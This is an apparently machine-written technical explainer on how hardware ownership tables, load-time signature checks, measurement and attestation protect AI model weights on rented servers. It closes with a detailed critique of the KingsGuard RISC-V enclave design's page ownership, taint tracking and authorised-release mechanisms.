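# Hardware ownership tables and load-time verification as assurance for AI model serving

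## Untrusted hosts, enclaves and what a load-time check proves

Confidential computing is a family of hardware techniques for running a program on a machine without having to trust the machine's owner. Ownership tables and load-time verification are two parts of it. An ownership table records which protected program owns each piece of a computer's physical memory, and the processor checks the table before allowing access to that memory. In load-time verification, the machine checks code and data as it loads them. Developers of large AI models are interested in both because they often run their models on other companies' hardware.

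A developer that serves its own language model from a cloud provider's machines can encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, while they sit on a disk or cross a network. It cannot keep them encrypted while the model answers a question. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, explains that the arithmetic needs direct access to the weights, inputs and outputs, and that methods for computing on encrypted numbers are not mature enough for models of this size. The weights are therefore unencrypted inside a machine the developer doesn't control. The developer wants to know that the machine is running the software it approved to serve the model, and that the host can neither read the weights nor alter the program. "Host" here means the provider's machine together with its operating system, firmware and hypervisor, the software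 that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones.

An ordinary server offers neither assurance. According to the *Security Model* documentation from Cohere, which sells hosted language models, an infrastructure provider can normally read anything in host memory. Providers respond with background checks on staff, access audits and separated networks. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer from the vendor Confidential.ai, calls such controls "administrative rather than cryptographic". They restrain the people who run the machine but don't remove its ability to read that memory.

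### Why an operating system can read everything

Processors run code at different levels of privilege. RISC-V, an open processor design popular with researchers, has three main levels. User mode is for applications, supervisor mode is for the operating system, and machine mode is for firmware and direct control of the hardware (Wilde, Briongos and colleagues, 2026, *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments*). An optional hypervisor mode sits between supervisor mode and machine mode. Only machine mode has "unfettered access to the whole machine", in the words of the official RISC-V manual.

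In practice, an operating system faces almost no limit on what it can see, because it controls access to memory. Hardware and operating systems handle memory in pages, usually of 4 KiB each. An application uses virtual addresses, and a circuit called the memory management unit translates them into physical ones by looking them up in page tables. Each entry in a page table holds the number of a physical page and the permissions that apply to it. The operating system writes these tables and the processor enforces whatever they contain, as *Domain Page-Table Isolation* (2021) describes for ordinary desktop and server chips.

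This works well for keeping one application out of another's memory, but it doesn't protect the model from the operating system, which can add an entry that points one of its own addresses at any page the model occupies, then read or overwrite the weights there. The RISC-V manual (RISC-V, 2021) specifies that supervisor code faults when it touches an application's page unless a control bit called SUM is on. Because the operating system controls that bit, the check catches programming mistakes but can't stop a malicious operating system.

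Renting a whole virtual machine does not help much either. The customer runs its own operating system and writes its own page tables, but those tables only translate to what the virtual machine treats as physical addresses. The hypervisor writes a second set of tables that translates these into real physical addresses.

### The ownership check

An enclave is a program, or a whole virtual machine, whose memory the hardware makes inaccessible to the host. An enclave that holds a whole virtual machine is also called a confidential virtual machine. Much of the literature prefers the term "trusted execution environment", which *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (Michaud, Ramezanian and colleagues, 2025) defines as an environment that, with help from the hardware, gives some level of assurance about the confidentiality of data and the integrity of data and code.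 The level of assurance differs a good deal between designs.

The host still schedules an enclave's program, finds memory for it and carries its network traffic, so the operating system has to manage memory that it may not read. In RISC-V designs, this is made possible by a security monitor, which is trusted software that runs in machine mode, with more privilege than the operating system. (Intel's SGX puts the equivalent logic in the processor's microcode.) *Sanctorum* (Lebedev, Hogan and colleagues, 2018) describes a generic monitor of this kind. The operating system proposes how to allocate memory, and the monitor only verifies that the proposal leaves every enclave's memory exclusive to that enclave. The monitor keeps a map from each resource to its owner, in memory that the operating system cannot access. Before a page passes to a new owner, the old owner has to give it up and the monitor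 has to ensure that it is cleaned.

An ownership table stores that map in a form the hardware can check on each access. It has one row per physical page, which holds the enclave identifier (EID) of the page's owner, or a reserved value such as zero if no enclave owns the page. A processor register holds the EID of the enclave that is running. *KingsGuard*, a research processor (Allaqband, Deepanjali S and colleagues, 2026), uses almost exactly this arrangement.

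Suppose that enclave 7 holds the model, and that some of the weights lie in physical page 1,443. A legitimate read goes like this:

1. The inference program, running as enclave 7, requests the contents of a virtual address.
2. The memory management unit walks the page tables and arrives at physical page 1,443.
3. The processor looks up row 1,443 of the ownership table and finds the number 7.
4. It compares this with the register for the running enclave, which also holds 7, and the read goes ahead.

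Now the operating system tries to read the same page by writing a page-table entry that points one of its own addresses at page 1,443, with full permissions. Step 2 succeeds, since the operating system wrote the tables. In step 3 the hardware again finds 7. But no enclave is running, so the register holds zero, the numbers differ, and the hardware refuses the access. Nothing an attacker writes in the page tables can change that outcome.

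The bare check, however, depends on who requests a page, not on the address at which the page appears. If a malicious host swapped two pages that both belong to enclave 7, both rows would still hold a 7, and both reads would succeed but return the wrong contents. Sanctorum prevents this by giving each enclave private page tables, while AMD's table stores both the page's owner and the address at which the page should appear to its owner.

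Devices are another gap, because a network card or graphics processor can read memory without going through the processor core that performs the comparison. Lebedev and colleagues therefore include the ability to restrict such access in their list of what a monitor needs from its hardware.

### Secure boot, signature checks, measurement and attestation

An ownership table protects malicious code inside an enclave just as it protects approved code, so the developer also needs to know what the machine loaded. Four mechanisms are relevant here, and people often use their names interchangeably.

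| Mechanism | What happens | Who learns the result |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | At power-on, each stage of start-up code verifies the signature on the next stage before running it | Whoever operates the machine |
| Signature check | Software on the machine verifies that some material is unchanged since the holder of a key signed it | The operator of that machine, if the software reports it |
| Measurement | A trusted component computes a cryptographic hash of what it loaded into an enclave | Nobody, until someone obtains the hash and has a value to compare it with |
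| Attestation | The hardware signs a statement that reports the measurement to someone elsewhere | The distant party that verifies the statement |

Secure boot checks the signature on each stage of code before it runs, using trusted keys that the first code contains or can reach, and usually halts the machine if a signature is bad (Lacko and Švenda, 2026, *TPMSpy*). Enclave designs rely on it to establish that the security monitor is genuine. A remote user cannot tell from a machine's replies alone whether it booted securely, because a machine with secure boot switched off can send the same replies.

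Secure boot builds its chain entirely from signature checks, and a monitor can use the same check later, when it loads a program into an enclave. The check establishes who approved the material and that nobody has changed it since. It does not establish that the material is good or current. Last year's release still carries a valid signature even if it has a well-known vulnerability, so Wilde and colleagues make protection against the return of old versions a separate requirement. The larger difficulty for the developer of the language model is that the check happens on the provider's machine. The developer receives at best a log line reading "signature valid", which a dishonest host could write without checking anything.

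Measurement works differently, because it blocks nothing. The security chip in many PCs and servers, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), shows the principle. Software cannot write to its measurement registers directly. It can only extend them, by the rule

new value = h(old value ‖ new measurement)

where h is a cryptographic hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so a malicious component that loads late in the sequence cannot erase the trace of its own loading. Sanctorum's monitor builds an enclave's measurement in a similar way, extending a hash as it creates the enclave, reserves its page tables, and loads its pages and threads. The hash leaves out physical addresses, so that two identical enclaves on different machines produce the same number and an outsider can know in advance what to expect.

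The measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe. Asad and colleagues describe this as "identity, not behavior". If somebody slipped a backdoor into the image before launch, the hardware will report the hash of the backdoored image. The measurement also describes only the starting state. Lebedev and colleagues add the condition that the enclave, the monitor and the hardware must preserve the enclave's integrity afterwards. Load-time verification and ownership tables therefore depend on each other. Without an ownership table or something equivalent, the host may have rewritten the program a second after it was measured, even if the measurement was perfect.

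Attestation lets the developer check what was loaded into the enclave. In Sanctorum's version, the developer and the enclave first agree on a shared encryption key over the untrusted network. The developer sends a new random number, and a trusted signing component on the machine signs it together with the enclave's measurement, using a key that certificates link to the hardware. The developer then checks the certificates and the signature, checks the random number to make sure the host isn't replaying an old statement, and compares the measurement with the one expected from the approved build. If everything matches, the developer can send secrets over the encrypted channel. Two enclaves on the same machine don't need a signature, because the monitor passes the message between them and attaches the sender's measurement.

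The obvious secret to send is the key that decrypts the weights. *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference architecture for attestation, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes a use case in which a manufacturer releases a machine-learning model, or the key to one already on the device, only after the device passes attestation. This is called key release, and it uses attestation to control access to the model rather than only to report on the device. The RFC's example concerns devices sold to customers, but the same pattern fits a rented server.

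They also separate the verifier, which appraises the evidence, from the relying party, which acts on the verdict. This distinction matters in the cloud because if the provider runs the verifier, the developer still has to take the provider's word. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) concludes that a verifier unwilling to trust the provider blindly must be able to reconstruct the whole chain of evidence and check each link, which calls for open formats and preferably open-source firmware.

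A chain of boot measurements can have gaps even when nobody has tampered with it. Lacko and Švenda recorded the traffic between virtualised Linux systems and their TPMs across versions 245 to 258 (2020 to 2025) of systemd, a service manager used by many Linux systems. They found undocumented changes in behaviour, and inconsistent measurements of some services that prevented reliable remote attestation on the affected systems. These systems were not enclaves, but confidential virtual machines have begun to use the same measured-boot techniques, so similar problems there would be unsurprising.

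### What has to be covered

The serving stack is the software between a user's request and the model's answer. Its lowest layers are the firmware and the hypervisor. The layers above them are the virtual machine's bootloader and operating system, the drivers, the inference program that loads the weights and runs the model, its configuration files, and the services that receive and route requests. Most of the arithmetic happens on a GPU or similar accelerator, which has its own firmware and memory.

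Whether a particular system gives the developer its two assurances depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Who can write the ownership table? Anyone who can change a row can take over a page. *SoK* (2022), a survey of hardware-supported enclaves, makes it a condition of isolation that trusted software alone controls such settings. Where the table is stored matters too, since registers inside the chip are harder to tamper with than rows in ordinary memory modules.

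2. What does the check cover? A hash of the start-up image may leave out a configuration file that the program reads an hour later, or weights that arrive over the network. An approved program with the wrong settings can pass.

3. Can a distant developer verify it? That takes a signing key rooted in the hardware, a reference measurement, and a way to connect that measurement to code somebody has inspected. A signature check that stays on the machine meets none of these conditions.

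4. Does the protection reach the accelerator? Prompts, weights and intermediate results all pass through GPU memory, as Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* points out, so an enclave that ends at the main processor leaves them exposed on the chip that does most of the work.

5. Which attackers do the designers exclude? Nearly all of them exclude denial of service, because whoever controls the power can stop the machine; that costs the developer availability and leaves the weights secret. Michaud and colleagues also put hardware attacks and flaws in the enclave's own code out of scope. Asad and colleagues add side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from timing or from traces in shared parts of the processor. The exclusion of physical attacks is an awkward one for a cloud customer. The company that operates the hypervisor usually also owns the building where the servers stand,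 and the customer has to trust it in the second role while distrusting it in the first.

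## KingsGuard's page ownership and signed sections

KingsGuard is a research design that adds enclaves to a RISC-V processor. Allaqband and colleagues, from the Indian Institutes of Technology in Madras and Bombay, published it in November 2026 at CCS, a major computer security conference. They modified an existing processor, the Shakti C-class, and ran Linux on the modified version using a programmable chip (an FPGA). The design combines an ownership table with a signature check at load time. Its table is about as simple as such a table can be, which makes KingsGuard a good example of what the two mechanisms give a model developer and of their limits.

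KingsGuard is designed mainly to control how sensitive data leaves an enclave, rather than to keep the operating system out of enclave memory. Enclave designers usually assume that the program inside has no exploitable bugs. Allaqband and colleagues assume that it may have some, so their hardware tracks sensitive data through the running program and lets it leave only by routes the developer has approved. This tracking builds on the ownership table and the calls that manage enclaves. The team modelled both on Intel's SGX, partly because researchers know its threat model well and partly because SGX was the most common target of the attacks the team wanted to stop.

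Enclave programs run in user mode, Linux in supervisor mode and the security monitor in machine mode. Allaqband and colleagues assume that an attacker may control Linux. They trust the monitor fully and the enclave less, assuming that its author means well but makes mistakes. This probably explains much of what follows, since designers who assume the program is honest have little reason to check which program it is.

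RISC-V International's *RISC-V Privileged ISA Specification* describes machine-mode code as "usually inherently trusted". A bug there could undo every other protection, which is a reason to keep the monitor small. KingsGuard added 341 lines of code to an existing small kernel to build its monitor, and 90 lines to Linux.

### One number per page

KingsGuard keeps its Ownership Table in 64-bit registers inside the processor. Every entry starts at zero, which leaves the page open to anyone. The register for the running enclave is called CurrEID. The hardware allows an access to page *p* if

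table[*p*] = 0 or table[*p*] = CurrEID

and refuses it otherwise. (One passage in the paper gives only the second condition. An enclave could then never touch ordinary memory, which the rest of the design requires it to do.)

Suppose that enclave 7 again holds the language model and that enclave 9 belongs to another customer on the same machine. Four pages are enough to show every case:

| Physical page | What it holds | Table entry | Enclave 7 (CurrEID = 7) | Enclave 9 (CurrEID = 9) | Operating system (CurrEID = 0) |
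|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,443 | Model weights | 7 | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| 1,444 | Code of the inference program | 7 | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| 1,445 | The other customer's data | 9 | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
| 1,446 | Incoming prompts, still encrypted | 0 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Neither the operating system nor the other customer can read the weights. All data goes in and out through page 1,446. All three parties can read and write to that page, so the developer has to encrypt whatever goes there.

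A KingsGuard entry has room for one owner and holds no separate permissions to read, write or execute. Two enclaves can't share a page privately, because the only shared setting is zero, which also gives Linux access. RISC-V International is preparing a more flexible proposal for larger processors. Sahita, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2025) explain in *Implementing Application Processor TEEs using RISC-V Supervisor Domains* that each protected domain in this proposal has its own table, with separate permissions to read, write and execute each region of physical memory. The trusted software can therefore give two particular domains access to a page while excluding all others.

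They also hold no virtual address, a more serious omission because it lets a host swap two of an enclave's pages. Sanctum prevents this with private page tables, and Wilde and colleagues describe the same arrangement in CURE, another RISC-V design. Allaqband and colleagues describe no such arrangement, and write that the operating system "retains scheduling and paging control".

The entries of zero make this worse. Linux could remap an address where the inference program keeps its data to an unowned page. The hardware would allow the access, since any enclave may use unowned pages. The program would then read values that Linux had chosen, and Linux could read whatever the program wrote there. KingsGuard's data tracking should prevent some of these leaks, because it blocks unauthorised writes of marked data to memory outside the enclave. It wouldn't protect data that the developer hadn't marked,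 or stop the program from reading false values. Allaqband and colleagues may have a defence that they didn't write down. As published, though, the design uses the table to keep a page's contents private but doesn't guarantee that the enclave sees the right page.

The table would also have to change to work on a server. With an 8-byte entry for every 4 KiB page, the table is 1/512 the size of memory. A server with 1 TiB of memory has about 268 million pages and would need a 2 GiB table, far more than a processor can hold in registers. For the prototype, Allaqband and colleagues report 837 extra registers for their whole basic enclave support. FPGA tools normally count one-bit registers, and 837 bits would hold 13 entries, so either the prototype's table covered very few pages or it used on-chip storage that the register count leaves out. A server version would probably have to keep the table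 in ordinary memory and protect it there, as AMD does.

### From creation to exit

An ordinary program outside the enclave, such as the process that receives users' requests, creates the enclave by calling ECREATE. On RISC-V, the instruction for such a call switches from user mode to supervisor mode, so the request first reaches Linux, which recognises it and passes it to the monitor. The monitor assigns a new EID and records the address at which the enclave's code starts. That address has passed through Linux, which is untrusted in this design, and Allaqband and colleagues don't describe how the monitor confirms that it is the one the developer intended.

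The enclave has no memory of its own at this point and gets pages one at a time, as it needs them. When its code touches an address with no physical page behind it, the processor raises a page fault. Linux picks a free page, copies the right piece of the program file into it and returns. The monitor intercepts the return. If the page belongs to the program's sensitive data, the monitor also installs 64 bytes of marks for it, one bit for each of the page's 512 eight-byte words. The page's entry in the Ownership Table becomes 7.

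Allaqband and colleagues don't say which component writes the entry. It must be the monitor or hardware the monitor controls, because if Linux could write to the table, it could set any page's entry back to zero and read that page.

To run the enclave, the outside program calls EENTER. The monitor saves that program's registers, sets CurrEID to 7 and turns on the data tracking. It then jumps to the recorded starting address, so the caller can't choose where the enclave starts running.

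The inference program still uses OCALL to request services from Linux, such as sending an answer over the network. The monitor checks the size of the outgoing data, copies it to ordinary memory and leaves the enclave. When Linux has finished, the monitor checks the bounds of the result, copies it in and resumes the enclave where it stopped. These checks prevent Linux from overrunning a buffer, but they can't establish that the result is true, so a program that requests the time or a file's contents from Linux has to treat the reply as untrusted.

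Interrupts need similar care because they can arrive while secrets are still in the processor's registers. KingsGuard sends interrupts to the monitor instead of Linux. The monitor saves the enclave's registers in protected memory, clears them, and only then lets the normal interrupt handler run. Afterwards, the monitor restores the registers and the enclave continues.

When the enclave finishes, it calls EEXIT. The monitor clears the general-purpose registers, sets CurrEID to 0, turns off the tracking and returns to the outside program. These steps don't change the Ownership Table, so the weights should stay in memory under enclave 7's number, ready for the next prompt.

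The design has no call that destroys an enclave, and Allaqband and colleagues don't describe how a page returns to general use. A prototype that only runs benchmarks can do without this, but a cloud server constantly reassigns pages, and the monitor has to clear each one first. If the monitor reset a page's entry to zero before clearing the page, Linux could read whatever part of the model was still there. Sahita and colleagues add that the monitor may also have to flush cached permissions. Temporarily moving an enclave's pages to disk raises further problems, which AMD's design addresses.

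### What the monitor checks at load time

Loading starts with the developer, well before the program reaches the provider's machine:

1. The developer labels the sensitive variables in the source code, and the compiler gathers them into a section of their own in the program file.
2. After compiling, the developer adds a section of marks (Allaqband and colleagues call them taints), with one bit for each 64-bit word of sensitive data.
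3. The developer also works out the paths through the program along which data may legitimately leave the enclave, computes a hash for each path, and adds these as another section.
4. Somebody signs the marks and the hashes.
5. On the provider's machine, Linux reads the program file, finds the two sections and hands them to the monitor.
6. The monitor verifies the signature and copies both sections into buffers that only it can access.
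7. Before it creates the enclave, the monitor checks that it has received both sections. If either is missing, it aborts.
8. Linux loads the rest of the program later, a page at a time, whenever the running enclave touches a new page.

The check in step 7 guards against Linux withholding the sections. Without the hashes, no path would count as authorised, so marked data could never leave and the enclave would be safe but useless. Withholding the marks would be more dangerous because it would turn off KingsGuard's tracking. The hardware would treat nothing as sensitive, and a bug in the enclave could then leak data.

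### What the signature covers

Allaqband and colleagues write that they "assume the sections T* and H* are digitally signed", where T* is the marks and H* the hashes. They don't specify a signature algorithm, who holds the signing key, or how the monitor gets the public key. They may not have implemented the check. Their account of the monitor's 341 lines lists the handlers for the four enclave calls, for loading the marks and hashes, for interrupts and for page faults, but doesn't mention signature verification. Leaving out such a standard component would be normal for a research prototype, but it would mean that the experiments don't test the signature.

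If the check works perfectly, it establishes that nobody has altered the marks or the hashes since the developer signed them, but neither of those sections contains the program.

The signed marks record which words of memory are sensitive, but they don't depend on what those words contain. Linux could therefore replace the initial values in the sensitive section, or swap one version of a model's settings for another, without invalidating the marks.

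The hashes come closer to describing the code, but they leave out most of it. The developer computes each one from the addresses of the jumps and loops along a path and the addresses they lead to, but not from the instructions in between. If a program encrypts an answer before releasing it, someone could replace the encryption step with code that makes the same jumps at the same addresses but leaves the answer unencrypted. The path would still produce the authorised hash, and the hardware would release the plain text. The hashes therefore don't show that a program is genuine. They are intended to stop an attacker who exploits a bug to send a genuine program down the wrong path, and this omission doesn't weaken them against that threat.

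It is also unclear what binds the two signed sections to a particular program. A signature over the whole file could bind them, as could a signature over the two sections together with a hash of the code, but Allaqband and colleagues describe neither. In the design as described, a host could pair valid sections with a different program, or with an older release that has the same layout.

### What secure boot is supposed to cover

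KingsGuard bases the integrity of the enclave's code on a separate assumption, stated with its threat model, that the processor has secure boot. From this it concludes that the monitor is trustworthy and that "only authorized, untampered enclave code can run".

The monitor loads at power-on as part of the chain that secure boot verifies, and it stays in place until the machine restarts.

The conclusion about enclave code requires a further mechanism. Linux loads an enclave program from a file, which may happen hours or weeks after the machine started, and the threat model allows for an attacker who controls Linux. Secure boot may have verified the Linux kernel at startup, but that doesn't help if an attacker took over the kernel afterwards. Something the attacker doesn't control would have to check the enclave's code when it loads, and the only candidate is the monitor, which checks the two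 extra sections.

Sahita and colleagues make this distinction explicitly. They expect secure boot to verify the machine-mode software that separates protected domains, and that verified software can then support fresh measurements and attestation for workloads that start and stop after boot. KingsGuard has the boot-time verification but no equivalent measurement or attestation for later workloads.

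The assumption could hold for the paper's case study, a program that monitors electrical transformers in a power grid. A manufacturer could build such a program into the firmware image of a single-purpose device, and secure boot would then cover it along with the rest of the image, although Linux would still have to copy the verified program into memory faithfully. This argument doesn't apply to a rented server, where customers bring their own programs and change them often.

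### Pages that arrive after the check

Loading on demand adds a timing problem, because the monitor verifies the signed sections before the enclave exists, but Linux supplies the code and data later, while the enclave is running.

Allaqband and colleagues give a formal rule for handling page faults. Linux loads the page, and the monitor determines whether it belongs to the sensitive data section. If it does, the monitor finds the page's position in that section and copies the corresponding marks into protected memory. The monitor does not examine the page's contents at any step in the rule, and the rest of the paper describes no such check. A page of code has no marks to copy, so the rule requires no further action from the monitor.

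The Ownership Table can't make up for this. Linux has to be able to write to a page to fill it, so the entry must still be zero at that point. The enclave's number goes in afterwards. From then on, the hardware protects the page's contents from Linux, including any changes Linux made while filling it. In the example, a dishonest host could put altered code in page 1,444 before the entry became 7, and the table would then protect that code from everyone else on the machine.

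Confidentiality also suffers because Linux copies the initial contents of the sensitive data section into memory and can read them. A developer therefore can't ship a secret in that section, but can use it for variables that will hold secrets later. The transformer program does this by receiving encrypted measurements and decrypting them in the enclave. The paper doesn't explain how the decryption key gets there.

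In principle, none of this would be hard to fix. The monitor already intercepts every page fault and keeps 64 bytes of signed marks for each sensitive page. If the developer also signed a 32-byte hash of every page in the program, the monitor could check each page against its hash as the page arrived. For a model with 140 GB of weights, the hashes would take up about 1.1 GB. The monitor would have to change the table entry before computing the hash, or Linux could alter the page between the two steps. The usual alternative, used by Intel SGX and several RISC-V monitors, is to load and hash the whole program before it starts.

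### No remote attestation

Allaqband and colleagues describe no remote attestation. They mention attestation only when discussing related work, where they mean control-flow attestation, a technique for verifying that a running program has followed an expected path. KingsGuard does not measure enclaves, has no hardware key for signing measurements, and sends no message to report what the machine has loaded to a remote party.

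This is unusual for a RISC-V design. According to Wilde and colleagues, the monitor in such designs normally measures an enclave's initial state, signs the measurement with a device-specific key, and stores the measurement next to the enclave's identifier. KingsGuard's monitor keeps a similar record, but Allaqband and colleagues list only the EID and the starting address as its contents.

For a developer who rents the server, this is a larger gap than the incomplete signature. The monitor checks only enclaves that somebody asks it to create. A dishonest host could skip ECREATE and run the inference program as an ordinary Linux process, which the monitor would not check. The program would answer prompts as usual while Linux read the weights from its memory, and the developer, connected only over the network, could not tell the difference. The host could also run the program on a processor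 without KingsGuard's hardware.

The developer can send the weights encrypted, but the gap also leaves no safe way to give the enclave the key. If the key is in the program file, Linux reads it while loading the page. If the developer sends it over the network, they have no evidence that the program receiving it is in an enclave. A provider could vouch for its own machines, but the enclave was supposed to make that unnecessary.

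Allaqband and colleagues write that their tracking and release mechanism could be added to any enclave design, including SGX and confidential virtual machines, which have their own attestation. The underlying system would then supply the missing parts, so it would be unfair to count their absence against the paper's main idea. But the combination doesn't exist yet, and a developer has to judge the design that the paper describes.

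### Attacks outside the threat model

Like most designers of enclaves, Allaqband and colleagues exclude denial of service and physical attacks such as probing, fault injection and invasive tampering. Excluding physical attacks leaves more exposed in KingsGuard than in some commercial designs, because the paper describes no memory encryption. The weights and the monitor's protected buffers are stored unencrypted in the memory modules. Someone with the right equipment and access to the server could read them there, and the Ownership Table would not stop this because it checks only the processor's own accesses.

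The paper doesn't discuss the related concern of hardware debugging. RISC-V International defines an optional debug mode that gives tools attached from outside the chip "even more access than M-mode". A provider that could switch this mode on would have more power over the machine than the monitor has. Sahita and colleagues address this by giving each protected domain a setting that permits or forbids external debugging, and they require attestation reports to include the setting. Without attestation, a KingsGuard user couldn't learn how the provider had configured debugging.

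KingsGuard also does not cover timing channels. Allaqband and colleagues designed it to work alongside existing defences and tested it with one, a cache that randomises where it places data.

The last exclusion concerns devices, whose requests bypass the comparison with CurrEID. Allaqband and colleagues assume that the platform forbids devices from accessing enclave memory, and note that earlier enclave designs assume the same.

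Enforcing that assumption requires dedicated hardware. Sahita and colleagues point out that devices stay active even when their protected domain isn't running on any core, so the protection tables of all domains must always apply to device traffic. Their proposal adds a unit that identifies the device behind each request and checks the request against the applicable table. The Ownership Table has no such connection to devices, so a KingsGuard machine would need a separate mechanism, and someone would have to confirm that the provider had set it up correctly.

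Even a perfectly enforced ban would be a poor fit for serving a language model. KingsGuard keeps all device drivers outside the enclave and treats device memory addresses as outside it too, so anything sent to a GPU leaves the enclave. The developer would have to approve a path for the weights to leave, and once they were on the GPU, neither the Ownership Table nor the data tracking would apply to them.

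## KingsGuard's data tracking, authorised release and measured cost

An ownership table controls what can access an enclave's pages, but not what the enclave does with their contents. In the four-page example, enclave 7 may read the weights in page 1,443 and may also write to page 1,446, which anything on the machine can read. If a bug lets an attacker make the inference program copy the first page to the second, the hardware will allow both the read and the write.

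Allaqband and colleagues list twelve published attacks and vulnerabilities that leaked data from protected programs. Nine copied the data out directly, and the other three used something both sides could observe, such as a shared register. Attestation would not help much against these. Attackers often exploit a memory bug by chaining pieces of the program's own code in an unintended order. Abera, Asokan and colleagues (2016) point out in *C-FLAT* that this leaves the hash of the code unchanged, so a check of the code still succeeds.

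KingsGuard therefore follows the sensitive data itself, using taint tracking. The hardware marks each piece of sensitive data, copies the mark to anything computed from that data, and checks for marks before data leaves the enclave.

### How the marks spread

Every 64-bit word of memory has a one-bit mark. The marks sit in a reserved region called shadow memory, which neither Linux nor ordinary programs can access. Each processor register has a mark too. While an enclave is running, the hardware applies four rules:

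- When an instruction combines two registers, it marks the result if either input has a mark.
- When an instruction combines a register with a constant, the result takes the register's mark.
- When the program loads a word from memory, the register takes that word's mark.
- When the program stores a register to memory, the word takes the register's mark.

When the inference program multiplies a marked weight by an unmarked number and adds the product to a running total, the total becomes marked, and so does everything computed from it. Nearly every number inside a language model is computed from the weights, so the marks soon cover all of the model's intermediate results.

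Marks can still be lost before the answer is produced. The load rule ignores any mark on the address, and although Allaqband and colleagues mention control-flow instructions among those they cover, their summary of the rules has no entry for branches. A simple program chooses the next token (a word or part of one) by going through the model's scores for every token in its vocabulary, recording the highest so far and its position in the list. The scores have marks, but the position comes from a loop counter that was never computed from a marked value, so under the published rules the chosen position has no mark. If the program then looks up the token's text in an unmarked vocabulary list, the text has no mark either. The answer could leave without any authorisation, although every word of it depends on the weights. Hijacked code could strip the marks from other secrets in the same way.

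An earlier RISC-V design closes this gap but makes programming harder. *BliMe* (ElAtali, Gunn and colleagues, 2022) stops a program with a fault if it uses marked data to decide a branch or as a memory address. One example is a function that finds the largest value in a list. The ordinary version faults at its first comparison of marked values, so ElAtali and colleagues rewrote it to select the larger value without branching. Developers have to write all code that handles secrets this way. In return, ElAtali and colleagues have a machine-checked proof, for a simplified set of eight instructions, that marked values can't influence anything an attacker can observe. Allaqband and colleagues offer no comparable proof.

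The store rule raises a different problem for weights that arrive after the program has started. A developer might mark an empty buffer in advance and fill it later, but storing unmarked values there would erase the marks. Decrypting the weights with a marked key would solve this, since anything computed from the key gets a mark. But the key would have to be marked when it arrived, and the paper describes no instruction for marking new data at run time. BliMe has an instruction that decrypts incoming data and marks it in one step. Allaqband and colleagues marked buffers in advance in their transformer program, so the prototype may treat this case differently from the published rules.

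### Checks at the enclave's edge

The hardware acts on the marks when the enclave touches something outside itself:

| Action by the enclave | What triggers the check | What the hardware does |
|---|---|---|
| Storing data in outside memory | The data has a mark and its release isn't authorised | Stores zeros instead |
| Reading or writing at an outside address | The address has a mark | Substitutes a fixed, harmless address |
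| Writing to a register that other programs can read | Any such write | Labels the register with the enclave's EID and gives zeros to readers with a different EID |

The check on addresses is meant to counter an attack called SGXDump, in which a hijacked enclave turns a secret into a page number and then accesses that page in outside memory. The secret itself never leaves the enclave, but the operating system can infer it by using the page tables to see which page the enclave accessed. The check on registers covers flaws like one in Apple's M1 chip, where two programs could communicate through a register they should not have been able to share.

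The address check applies only to memory outside the enclave. Linux appears to manage the page tables for the enclave's own pages too, so it could watch those in the same way. This could expose prompts, because a language model begins by looking up one row of a large table for each token it receives. If a row holds 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, it fills 8 KiB, or two pages, and an operating system that saw which pages the program touched could work out much of the prompt. BliMe avoids this by forbidding marked addresses everywhere.

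### Authorised release

An enclave that could never release anything computed from a secret would be useless, so KingsGuard permits release at the end of approved routes through the program. The developer lists these routes in advance, and the hardware computes a running hash to determine whether the program has followed one of them. For the *i*-th jump, call or return, the hash is

H_i = hash(H_(i−1) ‖ s_i ‖ t_i)

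where s_i is the address of that instruction and t_i is the address it leads to. The first step uses a fixed constant in place of the previous hash. Because each value includes the one before it, the final hash depends on every step and on their order.

The paper's example is a small program that encrypts some data with a session key and sends out an authentication code, a short value that lets the recipient detect tampering. The program reuses one buffer, first for a key and later for the code. An attacker who can overwrite return addresses makes it go back to an earlier step:

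| Step | Intended run | Hijacked run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copy a key into the buffer | Same |
| 2 | Derive the session key | Same |
| 3 | Encrypt the data | Same |
| 4 | Compute the authentication code | Same |
| 5 | Copy the code into the buffer | Copy the session key into the buffer |
| 6 | Send the buffer | Send the buffer |

The two hashes are identical through step 4 and differ after that. In the intended run, the final hash matches one on the developer's list, so the hardware removes the mark and lets the code out. In the hijacked run, the final hash matches none of them, and the hardware sends zeros in place of the session key.

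This works because the attacker had to change the route. An attacker could instead corrupt the pointer that step 5 uses to find the authentication code, so that it points to the session key. The program would then take the same six steps and produce the same hash, so the hardware would remove the mark from the key and release it. The release rule only requires the current hash to be on the list, and doesn't connect a hash to the data the developer meant to release.

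Abera and colleagues describe this kind of attack and explicitly exclude it from the scope of their own path-checking system. Allaqband and colleagues are less clear. They write that KingsGuard can prevent all twelve attacks on their list, including several that change a value after the program checks it but before the program uses it. Yet they note in their discussion of related work that such attacks can preserve the expected route and so evade path checks. KingsGuard would still block a leak of marked data anywhere off the approved routes, which improves on an ordinary enclave, but it would not catch corrupted data on an approved route.

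Loops create a similar weakness. KingsGuard adds a loop to the hash once, however many times the loop runs. Earlier designs also count the repetitions, and *LO-FAT* (2017), a hardware path checker, does so because an attacker can do harm by changing the count alone. The test program in *C-FLAT* controls a medical syringe pump, and its path hash was the same for every quantity of fluid, so the dose could be determined only from the recorded number of repetitions. In KingsGuard, a simple copying loop that sent 32,000 bytes instead of 32 would leave the hash unchanged.

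### Attacks that were run and attacks that were argued

Allaqband and colleagues report running two leaks that they planted themselves. They tested the transformer monitor, which looks for partial discharges (small electrical faults in the insulation). The enclave analyses the frequencies in the decrypted measurements and then encrypts the results.

For the first test, the team added a memory bug that an attacker could use to send out unencrypted data, and ran the program in gem5, a detailed processor simulator. The running hash didn't match the approved encryption route, so the hardware blocked the data. For the second, they added a register that ordinary programs could read and made the enclave write decrypted data to it. Code outside the enclave could read the data after the processor switched over, unless KingsGuard was in place.

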